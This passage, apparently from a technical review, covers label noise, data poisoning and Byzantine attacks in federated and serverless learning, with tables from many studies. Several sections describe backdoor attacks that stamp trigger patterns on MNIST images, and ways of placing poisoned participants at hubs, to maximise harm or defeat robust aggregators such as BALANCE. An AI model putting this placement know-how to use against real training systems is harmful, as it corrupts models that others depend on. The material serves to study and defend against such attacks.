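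After 50 rounds, the network's errors had done less harm than random ones at the same rate. Random errors reduced accuracy in a straight line. The network's errors roughly fitted a quadratic curve,

$$\text{accuracy}=g_0+g_1\varepsilon+g_2\varepsilon^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate and both $g_1$ and $g_2$ are negative, so the curve gets steeper as errors accumulate. At a noise rate of 20%, random errors also caused overfitting, which was not obvious with the network's errors.

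A likely reason is that a network's mistakes follow a pattern. If it labels 8s with a faint left side as 3s, a new model can learn that rule without memorising individual images. But a model that learned the network's labels perfectly would repeat its mistakes, so with 20% wrong labels it would be right only about 80% of the time. Random errors don't limit accuracy in this way, so longer training or more data could reverse the ranking that Yan and colleagues found.

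Ke and colleagues ran a related test on CIFAR-10 with 30 participants, using a network with 78.7% accuracy to produce the errors. The noise rates are 10–40% in their text but 1–4% in their chart caption, so we cannot use the result to decide which curve is right.

### When participants hold different classes

Liang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a heterogeneous split in which each of the ten participants held only three of the ten labels. They corrupted the labels in the pooled dataset at a single rate before dividing it among the participants. The table shows FedAvg's test accuracy, in per cent, under symmetric noise.

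| Wrong labels | MNIST, IID | MNIST, three classes each | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, three classes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2 | 98.5 | 90.8 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 95.7 | 75.0 | 85.9 | 59.4 |
| 20% | 89.6 | 57.8 | 80.7 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 81.2 | 46.7 | 73.9 | 40.6 |
| 40% | 71.8 | 39.0 | 65.0 | 33.0 |
| 50% | 60.0 | 33.6 | 53.5 | 26.3 |
| 60% | 49.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 20.6 |
| 70% | 37.3 | 22.4 | 26.3 | 15.5 |

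The heterogeneous split lowered accuracy on MNIST by less than one point when the labels were clean, but by more than 20 points when 10% of them were wrong. In the second case, the model misclassified about a quarter of the test images, two and a half times the error rate in its training labels.

Liang and colleagues may have divided the data by label after corrupting the labels, which could explain part of this. In that case, a participant without the label 7 could still receive images of 7s, all of them mislabelled. With symmetric noise, these images would reach nearly all participants. Most participants' models would then learn to classify 7s as other digits, and only the few participants with correctly labelled 7s would counteract this in the average.

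This would also help to explain why the more harmful type of noise depended on how the data was split. At 40% noise on MNIST, one-directional errors did more harm than symmetric ones when the data was IID (62% accuracy against 72%), but less harm when each participant held three classes (53% against 39%). With one-directional noise, the mislabelled 7s would reach only the participants that hold their one wrong label. But Liang and colleagues also found symmetric noise more harmful when they confined each participant's errors to its own three classes, so the stray images cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that class imbalance within each participant's data is responsible.

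The accuracy lost to heterogeneity rises and then falls as the share of wrong labels grows. The gap between the two CIFAR-10 columns is 18 points on clean data, 33 points at 30% noise and 11 points at 70%, where little accuracy is left to lose. The loss also depends on the kind of heterogeneity. When participants held very different amounts of data but the same mix of classes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise was 64%, almost the same as with an equal split.

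Liang and colleagues also gave each participant its own noise rate, between 30% and 50%, and limited its wrong labels to the classes it held. On CIFAR-10 with three classes per participant, accuracy fell to 17%, about half its level with a common noise rate of 40%. They concluded that differences in noise between participants make heterogeneous training harder. But on MNIST the same change raised accuracy slightly, from 39% to 42%, so the conclusion may not hold for easier tasks.

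In the three-class MNIST test, reducing the share of wrong labels from 10% to zero would recover more than 23 points of accuracy, while reducing it from 50% to 40% would recover about 5. With IID data, the same reductions would recover about 3.5 and 12 points. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on wrong labels when they are rare and on heterogeneity when wrong labels are common.

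### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks with more participants and more varied errors show broadly similar losses. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among 100 participants, with ten training in each round. Noise rates rose evenly across the participants, from 0 to 40% in one condition and from 0 to 80% in another, for averages of 20% and 40%.

Across three heterogeneous splits, doubling the average share of wrong labels from 20% to 40% reduced FedAvg's F1 score by 18 to 21 points on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues' models lost about 16 points of accuracy over the same step in both CIFAR-10 columns of the table. On CIFAR-100, FedAvg's F1 score fell by 12 to 14 points, about a third of its starting value of 32 to 40.

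Jiang and colleagues' results also support the finding that symmetric noise can lower accuracy more than one-directional noise when data are heterogeneous. At an average noise rate of 20%, FedAvg scored lower with symmetric noise in five of the six combinations of dataset and split. They divided the data before corrupting the labels, which is further evidence that stray mislabelled images are not the only cause.

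In *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the pattern of errors while keeping the noise rate at 40%. Some of their 20 participants mislabelled each class as a single other class, some spread their errors over all the other classes, and the rest fell in between. FedAvg reached 72.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on CIFAR-100. On brain scans with five classes of bleeding, its average recall was 26.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. There are no matching results with clean labels, so some of the shortfall may come from the heterogeneous data or the difficulty of the task.

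The next experiment kept the same images mislabelled, but participants now tended to choose the same wrong classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about two more points, even with a loss function designed to tolerate noise. Since shared errors do not cancel in the average, two networks with the same noise rate can lose different amounts of accuracy.

Human errors are often shared in this way. Peng, Zeng and colleagues trained models on part of the data and checked how often their predictions matched the wrong labels in the rest. On CIFAR-10, the predictions matched 13% of the human errors and 4.9% of the simulated ones. Human errors were also more harmful on CIFAR-10, where FedAvg scored 69.1%, about four points lower than with simulated noise. They were less harmful on CIFAR-100, where it scored 50.9%, ten points higher than with simulated noise. Jiang and colleagues put the error rate in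 the noisiest versions of both sets of human labels at about 40%, so the comparison is fair only if Peng, Zeng and colleagues used those versions.

They also tested pretraining. They first trained the part of the network that turns images into representations, using the participants' images without labels, and then trained the whole classifier on the noisy labels. Their reported differences imply that ordinary training after pretraining reached about 71.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 72.8% and 40.7% for FedAvg without it. Pretraining therefore seems to have added about ten points on CIFAR-100 but not to have helped on CIFAR-10. Without runs on clean labels, it is unclear whether pretraining made the model more tolerant of wrong labels or simply better at telling 100 classes apart.

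None of these experiments used a large language model. Jiang and colleagues included one news-classification task and said that studies of wrong labels in federated training had rarely used text.

### Why there is no single tolerable noise rate

According to Liang and colleagues' figures, an application that can accept a ten-point loss of accuracy could tolerate about 20% symmetric noise with IID data, on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. With three classes per participant, it could not tolerate even 10%. If the application needs 95% accuracy, a model trained on IID MNIST data still reaches that level at 10% noise, but one trained on CIFAR-10 does not reach it even with perfect labels.

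The loss of accuracy also depends on the number of classes. In Liang and colleagues' experiments with 40% symmetric noise and IID data, accuracy fell from 91% to 65% on CIFAR-10, a loss of just over a quarter, and from 74% to 44% on CIFAR-100, a loss of two fifths. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 but the same number of training images, so each class has a tenth as many examples.

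The form of the noise also affects accuracy. In *Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony*, Tsouvalas, Saeed and colleagues (2022) describe noise by its sparsity as well as its rate. Sparsity measures how concentrated the errors are. It is zero when a mislabelled cat could carry any other label, and high when the cat is nearly always labelled a tiger or a lion. They regard concentrated errors as typical of real datasets. In another of Liang and colleagues' MNIST splits, where the mix of classes varied randomly between participants, accuracy was 75% with 10% symmetric noise and 94% with 10% one-directional noise.

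Experiments with the same dataset, noise rate and averaging rule can give different results. With 10% random label errors on MNIST, FedAvg reached 88.8% accuracy after 50 rounds with five participants in Yan and colleagues' experiment, and 95.7% after 500 rounds with ten participants in Liang and colleagues'. Whether a noise rate seems acceptable may depend on when accuracy is measured, because accuracy can rise with further training or fall if the model memorises the wrong labels.

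Some tasks have no share of wrong labels, because no individual label is simply right or wrong. For example, Wu, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Federated Label Distribution Learning under Annotation Quality Disparity*, asked ten people to judge the emotion in each face or the quality of each photograph, and trained models to predict how the votes were divided. Here, a participant with poor data has labels based on fewer people's votes, which makes them less reliable estimates of opinion.

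## Does it matter which participants hold the bad data?

A given number of bad examples can do far more harm when they are spread across many participants than when one participant holds them all. For a fixed number of bad participants, well-connected ones usually do more harm, especially in networks where a few participants have most of the links.

Sabella and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about spreading bad data. They also conclude that no single participant, however central, can have a disproportionate influence on serverless averaging, but their results support this conclusion much less well than their finding about spreading.

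### Spread out or all in one place

The researchers trained a small convolutional network to recognise MNIST digits with 50 participants. To build each communication network, they added participants one at a time and linked each newcomer to one existing participant, favouring those that already had many links. This produces a tree in which a few participants (hubs) have many neighbours and many others (leaves) have only one. Networks with such uneven numbers of links are called scale-free.

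The bad data were again 9s altered to look like 4s but still labelled 9. The researchers altered between 10% and 90% of the 9s and divided all the other digits evenly among the participants. In the spread arrangement, every participant held about 120 9s, and the most central participants held only altered ones. When 90% of the 9s were altered, 45 of the 50 participants had no genuine 9s. In the concentrated arrangement, the most central participant held all the altered 9s (about 5,400 at the 90% level), and the other 49 shared the genuine ones (about 600 at that level).

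Participants trained for up to 1,000 rounds, with up to five local epochs per round. Each set aside a fifth of its own data to decide when to stop local training early. A participant with altered 9s would therefore have checked its progress partly against altered 9s. For comparison, the researchers ran the same arrangements with a server that included every participant in every round.

The table shows F1 scores from the best round of each run, with 90% of the 9s altered. With clean data, every score was at least 0.976.

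| Where the altered 9s were | Serverless, F1 for 4 | Serverless, F1 for 9 | With a server, F1 for 4 | With a server, F1 for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over 45 participants | 0.640 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.790 |
| All on one participant | 0.927 | 0.886 | 0.952 | 0.929 |

Pooled training on the same images scored 0.837 for 4 and 0.831 for 9, between the scores of the two arrangements. Keeping the datasets apart therefore helped when one participant held all the bad data and hurt when most participants held some. About 9% of all training images were bad in both cases, but the global contamination rate, the fraction of participants that hold bad data, was 2% in the first case and 90% in the second.

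The number of local training steps must explain the difference, at least with a server. If every participant took a single gradient step on all its data, averaging the results by dataset size would be the same as taking one step on the pooled images, so both arrangements would give the same update. Longer local training limits a lone bad participant's influence to its share of the weight, as in the earlier example with ten participants. But when 45 participants each fit 120 altered 9s, nearly all the averaged models have learned the same mistake.

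### Why the unaltered 4s suffered most

When the altered 9s were spread out, the F1 score for 4 fell further than the score for 9. Sabella and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the altered images helped the model generalise about 9s.

A simpler explanation is that the labels conflicted for images that looked like 4s. By a calculation that is not in the paper, the training set contained about 5,800 real 4s labelled 4 and 5,400 altered images that looked like 4s but were labelled 9. A model that could not tell these images apart could do little better than guess between the two labels when shown a 4. Images that looked like 9s had no such conflict, because all of them were labelled 9.

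Suppose the model calls a fraction $r$ of the real 4s "9" and makes no other mistakes. With equal numbers of both digits in the test set, the scores are

$$F_1(4)=\frac{2(1-r)}{2-r},\qquad F_1(9)=\frac{2}{2+r}.$$

With $r=0.5$, the formulas give scores of 0.667 for 4 and 0.800 for 9, close to the measured 0.666 and 0.790 for spread data with a server. With $r=0.53$, they give 0.64 and 0.79, compared with the measured 0.640 and 0.758 for serverless training. Misreading about half of the 4s therefore accounts for most of the drop in both scores. The score for 9 falls mainly because many images classified as 9 are really 4s.

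Overall accuracy fell by at most 10 points, which the researchers describe as mild, but this kind of corruption could hardly have lowered it much further. The 4s make up only about a tenth of the test images, so a model that got every 4 wrong and everything else right would also lose about 10 points. The F1 scores are therefore a better measure of robustness.

### The benefit of a clean neighbour

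When the altered 9s were spread over 45 participants, five participants still had genuine 9s. Sabella and colleagues plotted each participant's F1 score for 4s in one such network and found that participants linked to at least one of these five scored above the network average. They suggest denser networks may be more resilient, because clean participants would have more neighbours.

A clean neighbour helps because of how the models are weighted in the averaging. All datasets are equally large in this arrangement, so a participant with two neighbours, one of them clean, gives the clean model a third of the weight, even though clean models make up only a tenth of the network. Adding links would give more participants a clean neighbour, but each clean model would count for less in a larger neighbourhood.

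The server results indicate how much a denser network could gain, because if every participant were linked to every other, averaging by dataset size would give them all the model a server would compute. In the spread arrangement, a server raised the F1 score for 4 from 0.640 to 0.666, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.034 on the serverless score. A fully linked network would have recovered less than a tenth of the damage in this case. When the hub held all the altered 9s, the gain was about the same, from 0.927 to 0.952, but clearly larger than the uncertainty in that case. Networks of intermediate density could behave differently, but the researchers did not test any.

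### Speed of convergence

The paper concludes that serverless training is faster at first and server-based training is more robust in the long run, but only one of the cases in its results shows this pattern.

With clean data, serverless training soon came close to pooled training. When the altered 9s were spread over many participants, training with a server was faster, most clearly when few 9s were altered. When one participant held all the altered 9s, the two methods learned at nearly the same speed if the share of 9s altered was low or moderate. Serverless training was faster at first only when that share was high, and training with a server later overtook it. In a milder test, where each altered image was an even blend of a 9 and a 4, the two methods converged similarly whether the altered images were spread out or held by one participant.

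The early advantage may arise because the bad participant's contribution travels only one link per round in a tree, so distant participants train for a while without it, whereas a server passes it to everyone in the first round. These comparisons are based on learning curves, since Sabella and colleagues do not count the rounds needed to reach a fixed accuracy.

### Does averaging dilute a hub?

They argue that the concentrated bad data did so little harm because averaging prevents any single participant from having too much influence. The averaging weights, which follow from the dataset sizes in their design, support this when there is a server. With 90% of the 9s altered, the participant that holds all the altered images has about 6,400 of the 60,000 images, so a server gives its model 10.7% of the weight. When the altered 9s are spread out, the 45 affected participants together have 90%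 of the weight.

Without a server, the weights depend on the neighbourhood. A leaf has about 1,100 images of its own. If its only neighbour is the hub, the hub's model gets

$$\frac{6{,}435}{6{,}435+1{,}093}\approx 85\%$$

of the weight in the leaf's new model. Averaging does not dilute the hub for this participant. It replaces most of the participant's own model with the hub's in every round.

The hub's long-run influence on the whole network is also larger than 10.7%. Let $n_i$ be the size of participant $i$'s dataset and $S_i$ the number of examples in its neighbourhood, its own included. Repeated averaging by dataset size gives participant $i$ an influence proportional to

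$$n_i\,S_i .$$

Participant $i$ gives its neighbour $j$ the weight $n_j/S_i$. Multiplying this weight by $n_iS_i$ gives $n_in_j$, which is the same in both directions along every link, so further averaging leaves the influences unchanged. In a tree of 50 participants with these dataset sizes, a hub with 12 neighbours would have about 35% of the total influence, more than three times its share with a server.

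Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026), in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*, prove the corresponding result for neighbourhoods where every model counts equally. A participant's influence is then proportional to its number of neighbours plus one, which matches the two sevenths and three sevenths in the earlier three-participant line. The paper shares several authors with the study of altered 9s, but it describes "hub amplification", in which the network strengthens what a hub has learned, and "peripheral dilution", in which it suppresses what a poorly connected participant has learned.

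The hub in the experiment was therefore probably quite influential. It did limited harm, perhaps because the other 49 participants still had most of the influence and all had correctly labelled 4s and genuine 9s. A lone bad participant with more than half the total influence might have given a very different result.

An average over all participants can also hide severe damage to a few. If 40 participants had the clean F1 score for 4, which is 0.986, and ten leaves attached to the hub had 0.69, the average would be about 0.927, the measured value. Sabella and colleagues do not report individual scores for the concentrated arrangement, so readers cannot tell whether the hub's neighbours were much worse off.

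The design also changes several things at once. Moving all the altered 9s to the hub makes its dataset almost six times as large as anyone else's, which raises its weight and has other effects on training. The move also leaves the other participants with about 12 genuine 9s each, compared with about 120 for the clean participants in the spread arrangement. The results show that one bad hub can do less harm than 45 bad participants, but the researchers never put the concentrated data on a leaf, so they can't tell whether a bad hub does more harm than a bad leaf.

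### Moving bad data without changing the number of bad participants

Testing whether it matters which participants hold the bad data requires keeping the number of bad participants fixed and changing only who they are. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) used 100 simulated vehicles, 94 of which had data. The vehicles learned to recognise floods of malicious safety messages and exchanged models with whichever vehicles were in range. The poisoned vehicles flipped their training labels between "benign" and "malicious" but otherwise followed the protocol, so this is a test of bad data.

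Without poisoning, the average accuracy was 80.0%. The researchers then flipped all the labels of 25, 47 or 70 vehicles. They chose the vehicles by one of four measures: accuracy when trained alone, number of neighbours, average size of the vehicle's connected group, or share of time in contact with any other vehicle.

| Vehicles chosen by | 25 poisoned | 47 poisoned | 70 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
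| Accuracy when trained alone | 73.8% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Number of neighbours | 72.0% | 64.1% | 53.6% |
| Size of connected group | 70.1% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Time in contact | 73.2% | 64.3% | 54.0% |

In Demir and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned vehicles affected average accuracy much more than how they were chosen. With 25 poisoned, average accuracy differed by less than four points across the four selection methods, while increasing the number from 25 to 70 lowered it by 15 to 21 points. The selection method mattered more for the least accurate vehicle. With 25 poisoned, that vehicle's accuracy was 67% when the poisoned vehicles were those most often in contact, but 39% when they belonged to the largest connected groups. This minimum comes from a single vehicle and could vary by chance, but it again suggests that averages may hide local damage. The researchers did not test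 poisoning vehicles at random, so their results cannot show how much any of the selection methods added to the harm. Constant movement may also have evened out the vehicles' influence, since no vehicle kept the same neighbours throughout.

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues, 2024) did include random placement of the poisoned participants. In gossip learning, participants send models or parts of models to individual neighbours, which merge them with their own. They do not exchange models with the whole neighbourhood in synchronised rounds. The experiments used 100 or 150 participants, up to 30% of them poisoned, with 250 MNIST images each. The poisoned participants added a nine-pixel pattern to a fifth of their images and labelled those images 0, but otherwise followed the protocol.

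This is a backdoor attack, meant to make the good participants' models classify any image containing the pattern as a 0 while still classifying ordinary images correctly. Its success rate is the share of marked test images that these models classify as 0, excluding images of real 0s.

Poisoning the best-connected participants instead of a random selection made little difference in small-world networks, where participants have similar numbers of links. It lowered ordinary accuracy by another 6 points and raised the backdoor's success rate by 1 point. In networks where a few participants had very many links and most had few, it lowered accuracy by another 38 points and raised the success rate by 48 points. The attack was no longer stealthy in these networks, because the models had also become much worse at reading ordinary digits.

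Poisoning more participants can make up for their being less well connected. In another test on these uneven networks, each participant had only a 20% chance of being online in any round. Poisoning 40 participants chosen at random did slightly more harm than poisoning the 20 best-connected ones, by about 5% on marked images.

*Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) reports similar results with synchronised rounds. Five of the 50 participants stamped a white square on a fifth of their MNIST images and labelled them 0. Apart from ignoring one another's models, these five trained like the others, so the experiment comes close to testing bad data alone. It used Metropolis–Hastings weights, which give all participants equal influence in the long run.

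Position can still matter under such weights, because training ends after a limited number of rounds. To choose the most harmful positions, Gabrielli and Tolomei score a set of bad participants $B$ by the weight that the good participants $H$ would give it over $T$ rounds if they only mixed models:

$$\Phi_T=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{k\in B}(W^t)_{ik}.$$

Here $W^t$ is the mixing matrix applied $t$ times. In the line A–B–C from earlier, a bad participant in the middle has a score of 1/3 after one round and 2/3 after two. A bad participant at the end has 1/6 after one round and 7/18 (about 0.39) after two. Once the network has mixed thoroughly, each further round adds almost exactly 1/3 in both cases. The middle position therefore adds more to the score only until then, but in a large, sparse network that can take much of the training.

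The table gives the backdoor's success rate after 30 rounds, averaged over the good participants and five runs. For the last column, the researchers searched for the five participants with the highest joint score.

| Network | Random choice | Most links | Highest joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-connected core, sparse periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |
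| Links only between nearby points | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |
| Ring of ten tightly linked groups | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |

Choosing the participants with the most links more than doubled the success rate in the two networks with pronounced hubs, but made no difference in the other two. In a network where only nearby points are linked, the participants with the most links are often close together and reach the same neighbours. The joint score measures how much the whole set exposes the good participants, so sets that reach different parts of the network score higher.

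Gabrielli and Tolomei point out that the choice of participants would make no difference with a server, because every participant's update reaches everyone in a single round. More links do not by themselves mean more harm, because in a fully connected network every participant has the maximum number of links and no position is better than another.

Backdoor experiments measure how far a planted rule spreads, not how much wrong labels reduce accuracy. The good participants have no images containing the rare trigger pattern, so little in their training counteracts the rule. But if a hub mislabels ordinary 9s, its neighbours can counteract the error with their own correctly labelled 9s. Hubs may therefore matter more for backdoors than for label errors in ordinary images.

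Sakarvadia, Hudson and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence on position in *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning*, although their study was not about bad data. In a scale-free network of 33 participants, they gave one participant unusual data that no other participant had, and measured how well all the models learned these data over 40 rounds. When they moved the data from the best-connected participant to the second, third and fourth, fewer participants learned them. Giving well-connected neighbours more weight in the average helped the unusual knowledge to spread, but it would presumably also help a well-connected participant's mistakes to spread.

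How much a participant's position matters also depends on what data the other participants hold. In experiments by Palmieri and colleagues, learning proceeded almost identically across different networks when the data were IID, but the network mattered when some information was unevenly distributed. A hub may therefore pose no particular danger if its label errors resemble everyone else's, but if it is the only source of one class, its errors could reduce accuracy on that class across much of the network.

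### When participants send more than bad data allow

Other placement studies test Byzantine participants, not ones that merely hold bad data. Gabrielli and Tolomei also ran a Byzantine test, in which the five bad participants added a large fixed vector to every model they sent. In the scale-free network, this lowered accuracy by 14.1 percentage points when the attackers were chosen at random, 19.6 when they were the participants with the most links, and 20.5 when they were those with the highest joint score. In relative terms, placement mattered much less than it did for poisoned data. A backdoor learned from a few marked images fades as it passes from one participant to the next, whereas a strong enough false message does harm from almost anywhere in the network.

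Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested networks in which five of the 25 participants were attackers that trained on altered clothing images and ignored all models from their neighbours. Averaging therefore never corrected the attackers, whereas it would partly correct an honest participant with bad data in each round. In networks based on physical distance, attackers did the least harm when they were the most central participants. Final accuracy was then 34.3%, compared with 21.4% when the researchers placed the attackers at random and 20.6% when they spread them out deliberately. In sparse networks with hubs, central attackers did slightly more harm than attackers placed in other ways, with a final accuracy of 19.3% compared with 21.1% for random placement.

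Hubs can also defeat combining rules designed to resist bad models. *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel, 2024) tested two such rules with 128 participants, some of which sent random numbers instead of trained models. In scale-free networks, accuracy was still close to 90% when 30% of the participants, randomly placed, were bad. When the best-connected 25% were bad, accuracy fell to 5% with one rule and 15% with the other. Both rules kept accuracy at 89% when only the best-connected 15% were bad, so the failure came quite suddenly as the number of bad hubs rose.

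In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) needed only 5% of participants to plant a backdoor, but these attackers also magnified their updates before sending them. The researchers concluded that scale-free networks are the most vulnerable because of their hubs. However, their 60-participant scale-free network averaged 19 links per participant, compared with 12 in the small-world network and between 5 and 6 in the random one, so some of the extra vulnerability may have come from the higher density.

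Placement can also make a defence look better than it is. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated an earlier evaluation of a robust aggregator called BALANCE, with 20 participants, four of which had the marked images. In a random network, the backdoor worked on 39.2% of marked test images with the original placement and on 99.8% when the researchers moved the four poisoned participants to higher-scoring positions. In a ring, where every participant has the same number of neighbours, changing only the order of good and bad participants raised the success rate from 16.0% to 82.4%.

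## How does dataset size change the damage?

Under FedAvg, a participant with a tenth of the data has a tenth of the weight, so a given error rate does more harm in a large dataset than in a small one. Unequal sizes also make bad data harder to defend against, because participants can misreport how much data they have, and honest participants with small datasets produce erratic gradients that resemble those from bad data. When data are scarce, excluding a participant with slightly bad data can lower overall accuracy.

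### Few errors in a large dataset, many in a small one

With size weighting, participant $k$ with noise rate $\varepsilon_k$ adds $n_k\varepsilon_k/n$ to the average noise rate, which is its number of wrong labels divided by the number of examples in the whole federation. A participant with 10,000 examples and 2% wrong labels adds as much as one with 400 examples and 50% wrong labels, because both have 200 wrong labels. If all $K$ participants have equal weight, each adds $\varepsilon_k/K$, so the participant with 400 examples adds 25 times as much as the one with 10,000.

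The table shows the average noise rate for two participants, one with 9,000 examples and one with 1,000.

| Wrong labels | Size weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in the large dataset, 50% in the small one | 6.8% | 26% |
| 50% in the large dataset, 2% in the small one | 45.2% | 26% |

The average of $\varepsilon_k$ under size weights minus its average under equal weights is the covariance of $n_k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ divided by the mean dataset size. Size weights therefore help if larger datasets tend to be cleaner and hurt if they tend to be dirtier. Larger datasets being dirtier is quite plausible, since automatic labelling makes large datasets easy to produce. The upper bound that Ke and colleagues proved uses size weights, but their formula for FedAvg gives every participant the same weight. The two weightings agree only when all datasets are the same size.

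The argument for weighting participants by dataset size is that it reduces the variance of the combined gradient. *Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2021) considers participants whose gradients are averages over independent examples from one common distribution. If participant $k$ has $n_k$ examples, the variance of its gradient is proportional to $1/n_k$, and the best estimate of the true gradient is the average weighted by $n_k$. If two participants have 9,000 and 1,000 examples, an equally weighted average is as variable as one computed from 3,600 examples rather than all 10,000.

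This argument fails if participants hold copies of the same examples, because weighting by size counts those examples more than once. It also fails if some data are worse than others. To account for differences in quality, Nguyen and colleagues weight each participant by the inverse of its variance, which they estimate from how far its updates lie from the consensus. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights part of the optimisation problem instead of fixing them in advance.

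Wrong labels can also add a bias that does not shrink as the dataset grows. Suppose that each participant's estimate of a single number has a sampling error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n_k}$ and a bias of typical size $b$, which varies independently between participants. The best weights are then proportional to

$$\frac{n_k}{\sigma^2+b^2n_k}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $b=0.1$, a participant with 10,000 examples should get only about twice the weight of one with 100, but weighting by dataset size gives it 100 times the weight.

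Removing the server can make a large dataset either less or more influential. Doubly stochastic weights make it less influential because they give every participant equal influence, whatever its dataset size. Averaging by dataset size within each neighbourhood makes it more influential, because a large dataset increases both factors in the long-run influence $n_iS_i$ from the previous section: the participant's own dataset size and the number of examples in its neighbourhood. If nine participants in a ring of ten hold 1,000 examples each and the tenth holds 10,000, the tenth has 73% of the influence, compared with 53% under a server, so any bad labels it holds do more damage in the ring.

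### False dataset sizes

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that the server has no effective way to check the dataset sizes that participants report. Sizes can also be wrong by accident, for example if one hospital counts scans while another counts patients.

Robust aggregators are still vulnerable to exaggerated dataset sizes if they weight participants by the sizes they report. A weighted median, for example, resists bad participants only while they hold less than half of the total weight, and a single exaggerated report can give them half or more.

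Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, propose truncating the sizes before using them. Any reported size above a cap $U$ counts as $U$. To set the cap, the server chooses two numbers: $\alpha$, the largest fraction of participants that might be bad, and $\alpha^*$, the largest share of the weight that the combining rule can tolerate from bad participants. The cap is the largest $U$ that satisfies

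$$\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{top}(\alpha)}\min(n_i,U)}{\sum_{i}\min(n_i,U)}\le\alpha^*,$$

where $\text{top}(\alpha)$ contains the fraction $\alpha$ of participants with the largest reported sizes. The server does not need to know which reports are false, because the condition covers the worst case.

Suppose eight participants report 500 examples each, a ninth reports 2,000 and a tenth reports 20,000. Without a cap on reported dataset size, the tenth has 77% of the weight. If one participant in ten might be bad and the combining rule can tolerate bad participants holding 50% of the weight, the cap is 6,000, the total the other nine report. To tolerate two bad participants, the server must lower the cap to 2,000.

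If the report of 20,000 examples was true, the cap reduces the influence of the participant with the most good data. Portnoy and colleagues let honest participants keep training on all their examples, so their updates get less weight, but they still benefit from a larger dataset during local training.

The experiments used two tasks with very unequal datasets: predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaker as a participant, and recognising MNIST digits, with 100 participants. When all participants were honest, truncated sizes worked about as well as true ones, while ignoring sizes lowered accuracy, especially when the server took the median of the models. When even one participant sent harmful updates and greatly overstated its dataset size, using the reported sizes ruined training under plain averaging, the median and the trimmed mean. Truncation combined with the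 median or trimmed mean kept accuracy near normal, even when a tenth of the participants were bad.

In one of the MNIST tests, the bad participants trained normally on flipped labels and departed from the protocol only by exaggerating their dataset sizes. Exaggeration can therefore make ordinary label flipping destructive. The simplest remedy is to ignore reported sizes, which Portnoy and colleagues consider viable when the datasets are of similar size.

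They did not test truncation without a server, but a participant could apply it to its own neighbourhood. Suppose the participant has 1,000 examples and its neighbours report 800, 1,200 and 100,000. To allow for one bad model among the four, $\alpha$ must be 25%, and with $\alpha^*=50\%$ the cap is 3,000 examples. This cuts the largest neighbour's weight from 97% to 50%, which is still far too much for plain averaging if that neighbour is bad. Small neighbourhoods would therefore need a stricter limit or a robust aggregator as well.

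### Why small honest datasets look suspicious

Many defences give less weight to gradients that lie far from the others, but an honest participant's gradient can lie far away just because that participant has few examples. If each of the $d$ entries of a gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ for a single example, an average over $n$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/n$ in each entry. The squared errors across entries add up to about $d\sigma^2/n$, so the gradient typically lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ from the true one.

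In a model with 10,000 parameters and $\sigma=1$, the gradient of an honest participant with 100 examples is typically at a distance of 10 from the true gradient. If a bad participant has 10,000 examples and its wrong labels shift its gradient by 5, the distance is about 5.1. A fixed limit of 6 would restrict the honest participant but not the bad one.

Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, adapt the limit to the dataset size. Their aggregator chooses the gradient $s$ that minimises

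$$\sum_i n_i\,\phi_i\big(\lVert s-X_i\rVert\big),$$

where $X_i$ is the gradient from participant $i$. The Huber loss $\phi_i(u)$ is $u^2/2$ up to a threshold $T_i$ and increases in a straight line beyond it. Minimising squared distances would give the ordinary average, while minimising plain distances would give the geometric median, which resists outliers. The Huber loss therefore averages the gradients within their thresholds and limits the effect of those outside. A participant pulls on the result with a strength of $n_i$ times its distance, but never more than $n_iT_i$.

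The threshold is

$$T_i=T_0+\frac{M}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $M$ grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt d$, and $T_0$ is at most about the typical error of a participant with an average-sized dataset. In the example, take $T_0=0$ and $M=150$. The honest participant with 100 examples now has a threshold of 15 and keeps its full weight. The bad one with 10,000 examples has a threshold of 1.5, which reduces its weight to about 2,900.

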